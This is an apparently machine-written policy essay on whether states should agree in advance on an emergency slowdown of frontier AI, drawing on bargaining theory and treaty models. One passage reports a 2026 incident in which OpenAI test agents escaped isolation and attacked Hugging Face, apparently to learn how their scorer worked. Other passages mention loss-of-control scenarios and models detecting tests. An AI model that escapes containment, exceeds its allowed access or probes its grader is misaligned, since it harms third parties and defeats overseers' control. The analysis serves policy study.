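# Agreeing in advance on an international emergency slowdown of AI, compared with negotiating during a crisis

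## What an emergency AI slowdown is and who would have to agree

An emergency slowdown of artificial intelligence is a temporary, coordinated reduction in the pace of frontier AI development in response to acute danger. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments would order the slowdown together, and the companies that train the models would carry it out. To be of much use, it would have to take effect within days or weeks. Its strongest form is a pause or halt, in which the covered work stops altogether. States could make an advance agreement on what triggers a slowdown, who orders it, what stops, how each side checks the other, and how it ends. The alternative is crisis bargaining, in which they negotiate these terms after the emergency has begun.

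Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. This processing power is usually called compute, and the compute used in a training run is usually measured by its total number of operations, in FLOP. Many proposals for restraint start from a cap on that total. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a cap would not pause development even if states set it below what developers now commonly use, because better training data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. A cap on compute would therefore slow development, but halting it would also require limits on research.

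### Bans, regulation and company pauses

Some writers think humanity should never build AI beyond a certain level of capability. Finke observes that an agreement based on that view would contain no condition for loosening the restrictions, whereas an emergency slowdown makes no sense without one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much longer halt, which could last decades. It contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability, built with anything like present methods, would probably cause human extinction. States would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. The upper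 limit is lower than the compute used to train some models that were already public in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (roughly 4 × 10^24). The main attraction of an emergency slowdown is that a government could accept a few weeks of lost training after a specific alarm without being nearly as convinced of AI's dangers as it would have to be to sign this treaty. A few weeks would not solve the underlying safety problems, but they would give time to find out what happened and decide what to do next.

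Ordinary regulation mostly governs which models reach the public. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American authorities using export controls as an unofficial licensing system for releasing AI models, and China moving toward similar controls based on its existing review system. Each government does this on its own, in normal times. A developer barred from releasing a model can usually still use it internally and train its successor, so these rules leave much of the danger unaddressed.

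A company can also pause on its own while its rivals carry on. Most proposals from company leaders are milder than that. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing" the frontier, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he explicitly said this does not mean halting training. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article about the American debate in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would really slow down and that each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. An agreement between states with verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the others are keeping their promises, is meant to address that suspicion.

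### Whose consent matters

The United States and China come first because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke uses a similar figure of around seven months for the American lead. The Global Times article cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found a 2.7 percent gap in overall performance between the two countries' best models. The first two figures measure time to catch up and the third measures the difference in test scores at one moment, but the American lead is small by either measure.

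With a six-month lead, the United States could stop alone for three weeks and still be ahead. But it could not, on its own, remove a danger that Chinese developers are about to reproduce, respond to an emergency that starts in a Chinese laboratory, or keep a stop going for long as its lead shrinks. Chinese consent therefore matters more the longer the slowdown lasts. American consent is not guaranteed either. Kumari reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that the country must not lose its lead.

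Only a handful of developers in the United States and China work at or near the frontier. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic recur in the events of 2026, and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai released models that summer that came close to American ones. Few countries matter here. Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, cites Stanford's count of 59 notable models released by American developers in the previous year and one by British developers. Companies do not sign treaties, and their governments can compel them in various ways, but the companies run the data centres and see evidence of danger first. Lee and Hedlin note that no American federal law specifically obliges AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Until that changes, an American president deciding on a slowdown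 would depend heavily on what the companies chose to disclose.

The last group is the governments that host the chip supply chain. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and very few places can make them. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, a Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korea supplies much of the memory. These governments can do little in the first days of an emergency, since the chips that matter are already in data centres. They matter more later, when an outsider might use the slowdown to catch up. Catching up would take time, since the fastest anyone has yet built a frontier data centre is about four months, according to Finke.

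Because of this arithmetic, the list of necessary parties can be short. Scher and colleagues think that even a pact between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up, which is far longer than an emergency measure needs. Their draft starts with a council of only those two governments, partly because an agreement is quicker to change when few parties must approve. Other states have an interest in the outcome, and a long slowdown would need many of them, but a short one could begin without them.

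The leverage that chips provide may not last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the American chips it can still buy under licence because it is trying to build its own supply, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. He added that China was probably many years behind. Bessent is not a neutral judge of this, and if China is closer than he says, a plan that relies on the present supply chain will soon be outdated.

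### What might count as an emergency

Three kinds of danger come up repeatedly, and they would look quite different to the officials who had to respond.

In a loss of control, AI agents (models that carry out long chains of actions with software tools) act outside the limits their operators set, and the operators cannot quickly stop them. The failure is visible, although it may take time to establish whose agents are responsible. The immediate task is to shut down those agents. A wider slowdown becomes relevant if other developers' systems could do the same, or if nobody understands why the controls failed.

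Officials might learn from a test, without any attack having occurred, that a model has a weapons-related capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Governments did not have to treat that as an emergency, but they might have to if a test showed that the help was real and large, and several developers were about to release models with the same ability. Stopping further training would then keep the next models from becoming more capable, but it would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. According to the report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release and the warning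 could come late.

Another possible emergency is the rapid automation of AI research. If AI systems take over most of the work of designing better AI systems, each advance could speed up the next. Scher and colleagues think this could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for reaching the threshold run from 2028 to 2033. Bengio and colleagues are more reserved, treating a dramatic acceleration as one plausible course to 2030, alongside steady progress and a plateau. This could be an emergency before anyone is hurt, because the danger is that development outpaces people's ability to check it. The evidence would be mostly inside the AI companies, in measures of how much research their own systems do. Waiting for proof is also most dangerous here, because each month of delay would bring more progress than the last.

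Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A temporary measure eases the dilemma somewhat, since a mistaken slowdown that ends after a month does less lasting harm than a mistaken law. But even a month's halt is expensive, and governments would find it harder to order another after a false alarm.

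An incident in July 2026 gave this discussion a practical example. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal-only model, could break into computer systems. Its incident report says it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The agents were meant to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that about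 700 had joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked (figures from Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators cautioned that their methods may overstate how far the agents coordinated (Simon, 2026, *The Crowd in the Machine*). Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had carried out the attack.

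This event did not call for an international slowdown, because the damage was limited and one company could switch off the agents. But the more capable of the two models had never been released, so rules about release would not have covered it. Also, for several days no government could have known which developer to call.

### Four degrees of preparation

States can prepare for a worse case to very different extents.

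| Degree of preparation | What states have settled beforehand | What they must still do in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Binding terms with a trigger | Obligations already in force, and the condition that starts a slowdown or the procedure for deciding on one | Establish that the condition holds; carry out the measures |
| Standby text | A drafted agreement that they have worked through but not yet consented to be bound by | Make final changes and consent; carry out the measures |
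| Agreed contacts and procedures only | Who calls whom, on which line, with what information | Negotiate all the terms |
| Nothing prepared | Nothing | Find the right people, then negotiate all the terms |

A trigger can be automatic or discretionary. An automatic trigger brings the slowdown into force without a further decision, while a discretionary trigger only requires the parties to meet and decide. Two treaties in the top row of the table could therefore work quite differently in practice.

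So far, the arrangement in the top row has only been proposed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a technical and legal system that states would build in advance to prevent training runs beyond a critical size, and compares several measures that might serve as the trigger. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly so that leaders would have something ready to adopt once they were alarmed enough to want it. Their draft is close to a standby text in form, but researchers wrote it, and we use "standby text" to mean one that governments themselves have negotiated. Much of the value presumably comes from the negotiation, because it is how each side learns what the other will not accept.

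The United States and China have moved toward the third row. In September 2026 they agreed, in parallel statements, to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time, so for some years the realistic choice may be between the lower rows and a standby text.

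Whether it is worth moving up the table at all depends on whether agreeing early makes a slowdown more likely than negotiating the terms during a crisis, and whether a mechanism that rivals have agreed on can act in time. The July intrusion lasted three days, and OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop until more than a week after it began.

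## Why terms may be easier to agree before a crisis

The argument for settling terms early combines four independent claims: before an emergency, states have time to draft; officials make better decisions when they are not under acute pressure; neither state knows for certain whom the terms will favour; and each can promise something that it would later be tempted to refuse. The first two would hold even between close allies, while the other two matter mainly between rivals.

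### Time to draft

Two governments that both want a slowdown still have to agree on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that virtually every attempt at cooperation between states starts with this problem, whether it concerns arms, trade or the environment. Both sides would prefer any of several deals to no deal, but they rank those deals differently. They trade offers and counteroffers, or one holds out in the hope that the other will give way. Neither knows the other's real minimum, so both have a reason to bluff. This bargaining takes time, and an emergency that calls for a stop within days leaves little time for it.

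Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what happens after one. In a crisis, companies and governments would be having critical conversations for the first time, or acting without knowing how the others reason. Some other dangerous fields already have some of the necessary arrangements. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for states to pass on warning signals. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so people don't have to argue about definitions during a reactor failure. For AI, Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans. Each plan would specify the threshold for acting, the action, and the resources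 set aside for it.

This is a good argument for preparation but a weaker one for a treaty. Mengesha thinks that transparency alone, without legal commitment, may substantially improve coordination. A standby text would save most of the drafting time, but exchanging plans would also save some.

Governments also have to use the time before a crisis, and they may not. Mengesha lists reasons why companies avoid defining thresholds. The groundwork is expensive, a badly set threshold either causes false alarms or lets harm build up, and vagueness preserves bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Governments presumably have the same reasons. A text that they do finish can also go out of date. For instance, officials would have to keep revising a limit on training compute as algorithms improve.

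### Decisions under pressure

Political scientists studied how leaders behave in crises mostly because they feared an accidental nuclear war. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, summarises the general finding as an inverted U. Some stress improves performance, but beyond a certain intensity and duration it damages judgement. People take in information less well and think more rigidly and less far ahead.

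People can recover from a poor first reaction if they have time. When President Truman heard that China had intervened in the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with the crisis. George warns that a sudden crisis requiring an immediate response may not leave time to recover. An AI emergency could easily be like this.

The evidence is weaker than the curve suggests. George points out that the turning point differs between people and between tasks, and that many of the experiments tested students working alone on fairly simple problems. Political leaders are older, have more experience, and work with advisers. Holsti studied real decisions in *The 1914 Case*. He analysed messages between national leaders in the weeks before the First World War to test whether stress changed how they perceived time, how they saw their own alternatives compared with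 those of their allies and adversaries, and how they communicated. He later compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which did not end in war. George notes that none of the American-Soviet confrontations up to 1986 led to shooting between the two countries' forces, and he mostly credits their shared fear of nuclear war. So leaders under great pressure do not always choose badly, and fear of a common disaster can help them cooperate.

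This research supports leaving fewer decisions for the emergency. With a signed agreement, leaders would not have to work out during the crisis which data centres the slowdown covers. They would still have to judge whether the evidence was strong enough to act on, and that may be the most stressful decision of all.

### Who will be ahead

An example with made-up numbers illustrates the bargaining claim. Suppose an emergency has begun and one of two rival states is ahead in AI. If both keep racing, the outcome is worth 6 to the leader and 0 to the laggard. If both slow down, it is worth 4 to each. Slowing down has the higher combined value, 8 rather than 6, but the leader does better by racing and will refuse to slow down unless the laggard compensates it. The payment has to be between 2 and 4, because a smaller one would leave the leader worse off than racing and a larger one would leave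 the laggard worse off than losing the race.

Now suppose they negotiate earlier, when each state has an even chance of being the leader. Racing is then worth 3 to each on average and the slowdown is still worth 4, so both sign, and neither has to pay the other. The emergency and the terms are the same as before, but neither state knows yet which position it will be in.

Even odds are a special case. A state that expects to lead with probability *p* expects 6*p* from racing, so it signs without compensation only if 6*p* is below 4, or *p* is below two thirds. Above that level it wants a payment of at least 6*p* − 4, and its rival would pay up to 6*p* − 2.

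| Chance that the first state will lead | What it expects from racing | Payment it needs before signing | Most that the other state would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3 | None | 1 |
| 2 in 3 | 4 | None, but it is indifferent | 2 |
| 5 in 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Certain | 6 | 2 | 4 |

If the states can pay each other, a deal is possible at any of these odds, and negotiating early only reduces the payments needed. Kolstad, in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, measures the difficulty of an agreement by the side-payments needed to make it worthwhile for the states involved. In his simple model, uncertainty makes agreement easier. The size of the payments matters because rivals find them hard to make. Few governments would want to explain to voters why they are paying a rival to stop, and a leading state that stops first may doubt that the payment will arrive.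 Trade concessions might work better than money, but they also take time to negotiate.

The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs assumed. If racing were worth 5 to the leader and 1 to the laggard, the likely leader would sign as long as its chance of winning was no higher than three in four. The closer the race is to winner-takes-all, the lower the chance of winning at which a state would refuse. The example also assumes that racing still appeals to the leader during the emergency. If the danger were frightening enough to push the value of racing below 4, the leader would agree then, without an earlier deal.

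The two states may also disagree about the odds. Suppose one thinks it has an 80 percent chance of leading and the other thinks its own chance is 70 percent. The race is worth 6 in total, but they expect 4.8 and 4.2 from it, which adds up to 9. A slowdown is worth only 8, so no payment between them could make both prefer it. Waiting would help here, because they could agree on a payment once both knew who was ahead. Early talks work best when both sides are unsure who will lead, and they can fail when both are confident that they will.

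### What the American lead implies

The odds are not even for the United States and China. Finke uses a seven-month American lead, taken from a 2026 estimate by Emberson, and assumes that the trend behind it will continue. The real gap could be smaller, because the estimate may not fully reflect the strong Chinese models of summer 2026. It could also be larger, because comparisons generally cover models that outsiders can test, and the most capable model in the July intrusion was internal to OpenAI.

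The bargain depends on who will be ahead when an emergency comes, which may be years away. As a rough illustration, suppose that the United States' lead at that time follows a bell curve centred on today's seven months. If the standard deviation is also seven months, the United States has about an 84 percent chance of still leading, close to the "5 in 6" row of the table. Its chance falls to two thirds only when the standard deviation reaches about 16 months. If the lead shifted each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of seven months, reaching that level of uncertainty would take more than five years.

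On these numbers, the United States would not sign an even-handed agreement without a payment of about 1, half of what it would demand once its lead was certain. Uncertainty about who will lead therefore benefits China too, because it reduces the payment. China would pay least if it made the deal while Washington still thought China had a good chance of leading.

A confident leader might also sign because it does not know where the emergency will start. If the danger arises in an American laboratory, the United States may have to stop regardless of what China does, and it would then badly want China to stop too. Suppose a leader forced to stop alone gets 0. A one-in-three chance of this reduces the expected value of racing from 6 to 4, just as a one-in-three chance of losing the lead would. The July intrusion came from an American company's models, so this possibility is not far-fetched.

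The terms would also affect the two countries differently, in ways that are hard to predict. A cap on training compute would put the greater burden on whichever country relies more on very large training runs, and limits on using AI for AI research would do the same to whichever has automated more of that research. This balance could change if China builds its own supply of advanced chips. The uncertainty helps early talks and does not depend on the size of the lead.

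### Keeping a promise that has become expensive

Signing early does not remove the leader's temptation to race. Suppose both states signed at even odds, but one is clearly ahead when the emergency begins. The leader gets 4 by complying and 6 by racing, so it gains 2 by breaking its promise. It could gain more if the laggard kept complying for a while without noticing the breach.

A plan can be the best one when a government makes it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency, following an analysis that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published in 1977. In one of their examples, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. But if people build anyway, protecting them becomes the sensible policy, and people who foresee this will build. Kydland and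 Prescott concluded that governments often do better by following fixed rules than by choosing the best policy each time.

The same reasoning applies to a slowdown. If China expects the United States to break the agreement whenever it is ahead, the agreement is worth very little to China, which will not give up anything to get it. An American promise becomes valuable only if the United States would lose something by breaking it.

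In the example, the penalty has to exceed 2. The laggard can't impose it just by racing again, because the leader's payoff of 6 already assumes that the laggard is racing. It has to hurt the leader in some other way, such as by restricting trade or access to chip-making supplies. The penalty also has to be larger if cheating might go unnoticed. If the laggard has only an even chance of detecting a breach, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is as much as the whole slowdown is worth to the leader. Better verification would therefore allow milder penalties. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes the aim as making cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying becomes the rational choice.

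States often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. In Fearon's example, each side leaves the other's spy satellites alone because it expects retaliation in kind if it attacks them. Suppose that AI emergencies recur and that each side has an even chance of leading each time. A leader that cheats gains 2 now. If cooperation then ends for good, it loses 1 in every later emergency, because it expects 3 instead of 4. It therefore has reason to comply only if it expects at least two more emergencies. A state that expects to stay ahead has no such reason, since it would get 6 from every race. Nor does a state that expects the current race to settle permanently who dominates AI.

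Finke compares two ways states might hold each other to an agreement. In the more favourable one, signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. Finke assumes this will not be available, and that a great power would comply mainly to avoid damaging its reputation. Reputation matters most if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with states that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain. A withdrawal clause could help a little. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice. A slowdown of a few weeks would end before the notice period did, so a leading state that wanted to keep racing would have to break the agreement openly.

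### Models of early and late agreement

Economists have studied the timing of agreements most closely for pollution treaties. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) describes an old disagreement between Oran Young and Richard Cooper. Young argued that negotiators agree more easily when they are uncertain who will win and lose. Cooper thought that countries cooperate on a common problem only after largely resolving the uncertainty. Economists' models do not settle the disagreement in general, but they show which assumptions favour each view.

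*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) supports Young's argument. It considers three countries that know their total gain from reducing pollution but not how that gain will be distributed. If they negotiate while they all expect the same benefit, all three join and none wants to leave. If they negotiate after learning who benefits most, at most two cooperate. More scientific knowledge can therefore leave them worse off. The worked example above also has a known total and an unknown winner.

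Kolstad and Ulph instead make the countries unsure how damaging the pollution is. The countries are identical and stay identical. A country gains 1 by polluting, and each unit of pollution harms every country by γ. A group of signatories finds it worthwhile to stop polluting once its size multiplied by γ reaches 1. The only stable agreement is the smallest group that meets this condition, because any member of a larger group could leave and the others would still not pollute. The agreement is therefore smaller when pollution is more damaging.

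Ten countries and some made-up damage figures show what follows. Let γ be either 0.2 or 0.5 with equal odds. Kolstad and Ulph's formulas then give these results:

| When countries learn how bad the damage is | Countries that sign | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only after acting | 3 | −17.5 |
| Before deciding whether to sign | 5 if the damage is low, 2 if it is high | −18.5 |
| After signing but before acting | 2 | −21 |

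When states learn how severe the damage will be before they sign, the average number of signatories rises from 3 to 3.5, but the total payoff falls because the fewest states sign when the damage is worst. Learning this after signing but before acting usually gives the worst result. This case is closest to an AI agreement with a discretionary trigger, because states would join before seeing the evidence.

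This result probably does not carry over to the United States and China, because it comes from free-riding among many countries. With only two countries, the model's assumptions put γ between one half and 1, so neither has enough reason to stop alone, but they always have enough reason to stop together, and both sign regardless of what they learn about the damage. Since a short AI slowdown needs only two governments at first, Kolstad and Ulph's pessimism about learning is less relevant to it than Na and Shin's.

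*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) comes closest to explaining why the models disagree. It allows any number of countries and varies the source of uncertainty. The paper confirms Na and Shin's conclusion when countries are unsure how the benefits will be distributed. With four or more countries, three sign if they negotiate without knowing the distribution, and only two sign if they already know it. When countries are unsure about the overall level of the benefits, three sign whether or not they know the level, and learning it makes them better off because they can match their effort to the problem.

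Finus and Pintassilgo find that with ten or more countries, full knowledge combined with a suitable payment scheme leads to better outcomes than ignorance, even when the uncertainty is about distribution. Countries that differ more have more to gain from cooperating, and payments let them share those gains. With four to eight countries, ignorance still leads to better outcomes. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* also extends Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and finds no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning. Even the result most favourable to early talks therefore depends on modelling assumptions.

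Before an AI emergency, states do not know who will be ahead, which favours early talks, or how severe the danger will be, which favours waiting for evidence. They could agree early on how to share the burden and decide how strong the measures should be once they know more. Uncertainty about the danger can also discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay.

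None of these models is strong evidence about real negotiations. Kolstad and Ulph say theirs is meant to clarify incentives rather than to predict, and they report only limited support from a first attempt to apply it to an empirical climate model. The pollution models also assume that signatories do what is best for the group, which leaves out the temptation to cheat. That temptation may be the largest obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China.

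### Why lasting terms are harder to agree

Fearon's main argument counts against early agreement. Earlier theorists of cooperation stressed that states keep their promises when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon accepts this but adds that the same expectation also makes states bargain harder over the terms. If a deal will last for decades, a slightly better version is worth a long delay. He suggests that this helps explain the arms competition of the early Cold War.

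An advance agreement on AI is exposed to this problem. Suppose that even-handed terms are worth 4 to each state in an emergency, and that one state thinks it could get terms worth 5 by holding out for a year. If an emergency comes during that year, the state has no agreement to protect it and expects only 3 from racing, a loss of 1. If holding out succeeds, it gains an extra 1 in every emergency for as long as the agreement lasts. If emergencies are equally likely in every year, holding out is worthwhile when the chance of success is above one in ten for a ten-year agreement, but above one in two for a two-year agreement. The calculation is simplified, but it shows how much the length of the commitment can matter.

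During an emergency, both sides have less incentive to hold out for better terms, because each week of delay harms them both. This is an advantage of negotiating in a crisis, but only if the danger is already obvious to both sides and there is still time to reach a deal.

The natural reply to Fearon is to make the standing agreement short and renewable. This limits how long the agreement lasts, not how long any slowdown under it would last, and the agreement may never lead to a slowdown. A state that dislikes the terms can seek better ones in two years, so it has less reason to delay signing the first agreement. Narrow terms also reduce the reason to delay. Wagman proposes that the two countries agree only on the warning signs that would make both of them slow down, and leave aside a permanent limit on the speed of AI development.

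Short agreements also have drawbacks. Each renewal reopens the bargaining, and by then both states may know who is ahead, so a state that signed at even odds could refuse to renew once it had a clear lead. A short agreement also deters cheating less, because there is less future cooperation to lose. Automatic renewal would help, because a state would have to leave publicly instead of letting the agreement lapse. A two-year agreement still looks more achievable for the United States and China than a ten-year one, but the United States, with a lead of around seven months, would probably want something in return for signing even a two-year agreement.

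## The case for waiting and the record of past crises

Settling terms early only helps if governments will sign before a disaster, and many people who work on AI policy doubt they will. Some expect rivals to cooperate only afterward. Others would drop the idea of a slowdown and seek smaller agreements between the United States and China. Past emergencies give some evidence of how much preparation helps, and the AI incidents of 2026 were an early test of how the two governments would respond.

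### Waiting until inaction costs more

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of why rivals will not sign yet in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They argue that binding coordination on frontier AI is close to impossible at present, and that better summits will not change this. In their view, the United States has no reason to let a treaty constrain its AI companies, which include many of the largest, because it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspectors who would see its confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Middle powers want access to the technology more than they want strict rules, and international bodies lack the power to enforce anything.

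Governments also have far less money and expertise than the companies. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest data-centre companies in 2026. The European Union allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. Nations increasingly disagree about basic facts, which makes it hard for them to agree that a danger exists.

A crisis can change this quickly. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a rare, highly visible shock that draws attention to a problem. Such a shock shortens the time for decisions, weakens the people who would normally block them, and shows everyone the harm of doing nothing. In the bargaining example above, a leader refuses to slow down until the danger makes racing worse than stopping. If that is right, diplomats who press for terms now are seeking a deal that rivals cannot yet reach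 but may reach easily later.

Some of these obstacles matter less for an emergency slowdown than for AI governance in general, because a short slowdown needs only the United States and China at first. American reluctance and Chinese objections to inspection are harder to overcome. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks agreeing to slow the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

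But Wilkinson and colleagues do not conclude that states should simply wait. The opportunity a crisis creates ends as attention moves elsewhere and interests regroup, and unprepared governments may write bad rules or none.

The first disaster may also come too late to learn from. Waiting for visible harm is reasonable if the early harm is bearable and comes well before any irreversible harm. Break-ins by AI agents might follow that pattern, since the July intrusion did limited damage, but an AI-designed pathogen or the rapid automation of AI research might not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described the same problem in military AI to VOA. He expects deadly mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and wants states to work through the scenarios before then.

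### Planning for the wrong emergency

An AI agreement made in advance could prepare for the wrong emergency. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans were mainly about influenza. Similarly, an agreement that only halted large training runs would have done nothing about the July intrusion, because OpenAI had already trained the models and was testing them.

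Drafting the agreement in parts would help. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements that states prepare in advance and can deploy quickly. States would fix the scope, the main obligations, the vocabulary and the general approach to compliance. They would keep the rest modular, so that they could match the sectors, actors and measures to the crisis, and would use existing enforcement bodies where possible. Halting training and shutting down agents that are already running could then be separate modules. A modular agreement would be somewhat slower to use than a fixed one, since a state that dislikes a measure could argue about which module applies, but states would still have much less to negotiate than if they had prepared nothing.

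A poor text may also be hard to get rid of. Changing a treaty usually needs the consent of the states that signed it, and any state that benefits from a flaw can refuse. Governments could point to a weak agreement as evidence that they had dealt with the problem. These are serious objections to a permanent treaty written now, when nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like. They are weaker against an agreement that expires after two years, and weaker still against a standby text, which binds no one. But a standby text would still shape later negotiations, because people in a hurry tend to start from whatever draft they have.

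### Whether a brake encourages speed

A government that believes it can stop in an emergency may take more risks beforehand. Suppose two rivals face a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster that would do 100 units of harm to each. Either can speed up to gain an advantage over the other worth 4 units, but doing so raises the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. That adds 5 units to its own expected harm, more than the advantage is worth, so neither speeds up.

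Now suppose they agree on an emergency slowdown that would halve the damage. The risk from speeding up now adds only 2.5 to each state's expected loss, so both speed up, and their advantages cancel out. The chance of disaster is now 20 percent and the damage is 50, so the expected loss is 10, the same as before the agreement.

The outcome therefore depends on how well the brake works. If it prevents four fifths of the damage, the expected loss falls to 4 even though both states are going faster. If the states expect it to halve the damage but it prevents only a fifth, the loss rises to 16. An untested brake that everyone trusts could be worse than having no brake, which is a good reason to rehearse the procedure and publish what went wrong.

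Economists have argued about this effect in road safety since 1975, when Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives the equipment saved. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Nobody has measured it for AI. The example also applies only if fear of disaster is holding governments back now, since a government that is already racing has little caution to lose. There isn't much sign of that fear in Washington. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA.

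A slowdown that holds everyone at their current level creates another incentive to hurry. Whoever is ahead when it begins stays ahead while it lasts, so a state that expects one may rush to finish its largest training run first. Better safety equipment alone would not remove that incentive. Negotiators would have to address it when they chose the trigger and the terms for restarting.

### Smaller restraints instead of a pause

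Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, thinks the two powers should aim for something else. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he examines the most defensible form of the pause proposal, a conditional slowdown at the frontier with agreed thresholds and verification. He thinks it fails because each state must give up an advantage today without being able to confirm that its rival is doing the same. He still sees nuclear arms control as a good model for red lines and crisis communication, but not for enforcement, because data, algorithms, chips and talent are spread across the world economy and can't be inspected like a centrifuge plant.

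Amir prefers restraints that each side wants to observe whatever the other does. One is a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, with enough time and information to decide. A military whose systems can escalate a conflict without permission endangers itself first. The other is a direct line between the major powers for use when an automated system raises an alarm. Amir expects the two sides to build a small record of trust each time they both observe these restraints, and he thinks middle powers such as Australia could draft the standards that rivals will not propose to each other.

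His forecast of what the two powers would accept looks accurate so far. In September their leaders agreed on an incident channel, and in November, by the American account, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Both agreements resemble the restraints he recommends.

His evidence that a pause would fail is weaker. He points out that after the United States restricted chip exports, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year. But China never agreed to those restrictions, and a year is much longer than an emergency slowdown would last. He also describes an American government order of June 2026 that made Anthropic suspend its strongest models. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for every user, and it said that rival systems could already reproduce the flaw that worried officials. This is a good argument against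 one government stopping one company, but it also supports getting the others to stop at the same time.

The narrow restraints may need more trust than Amir acknowledges. According to VOA, Liao believes China's military wants AI so it can decide faster than its adversaries. A commander who expects the other side to remove the human from the decision will be tempted to do the same. Neither restraint would slow the training of a dangerous model. An incident channel would help with an emergency slowdown, but the people using it would still have to decide what to do.

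### Three crises outside AI

Wilkinson and colleagues used written sources and expert interviews to learn when crises lead to cooperation. The three crises they studied differed in scale and in how governments responded.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared and banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries lent emergency money, guaranteed banks and bailed some out. They could act quickly because they already had the staff and legal powers. The G20, a group of large economies whose finance ministers had met since 1999, became the main forum for coordination. Its leaders first met in November 2008, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

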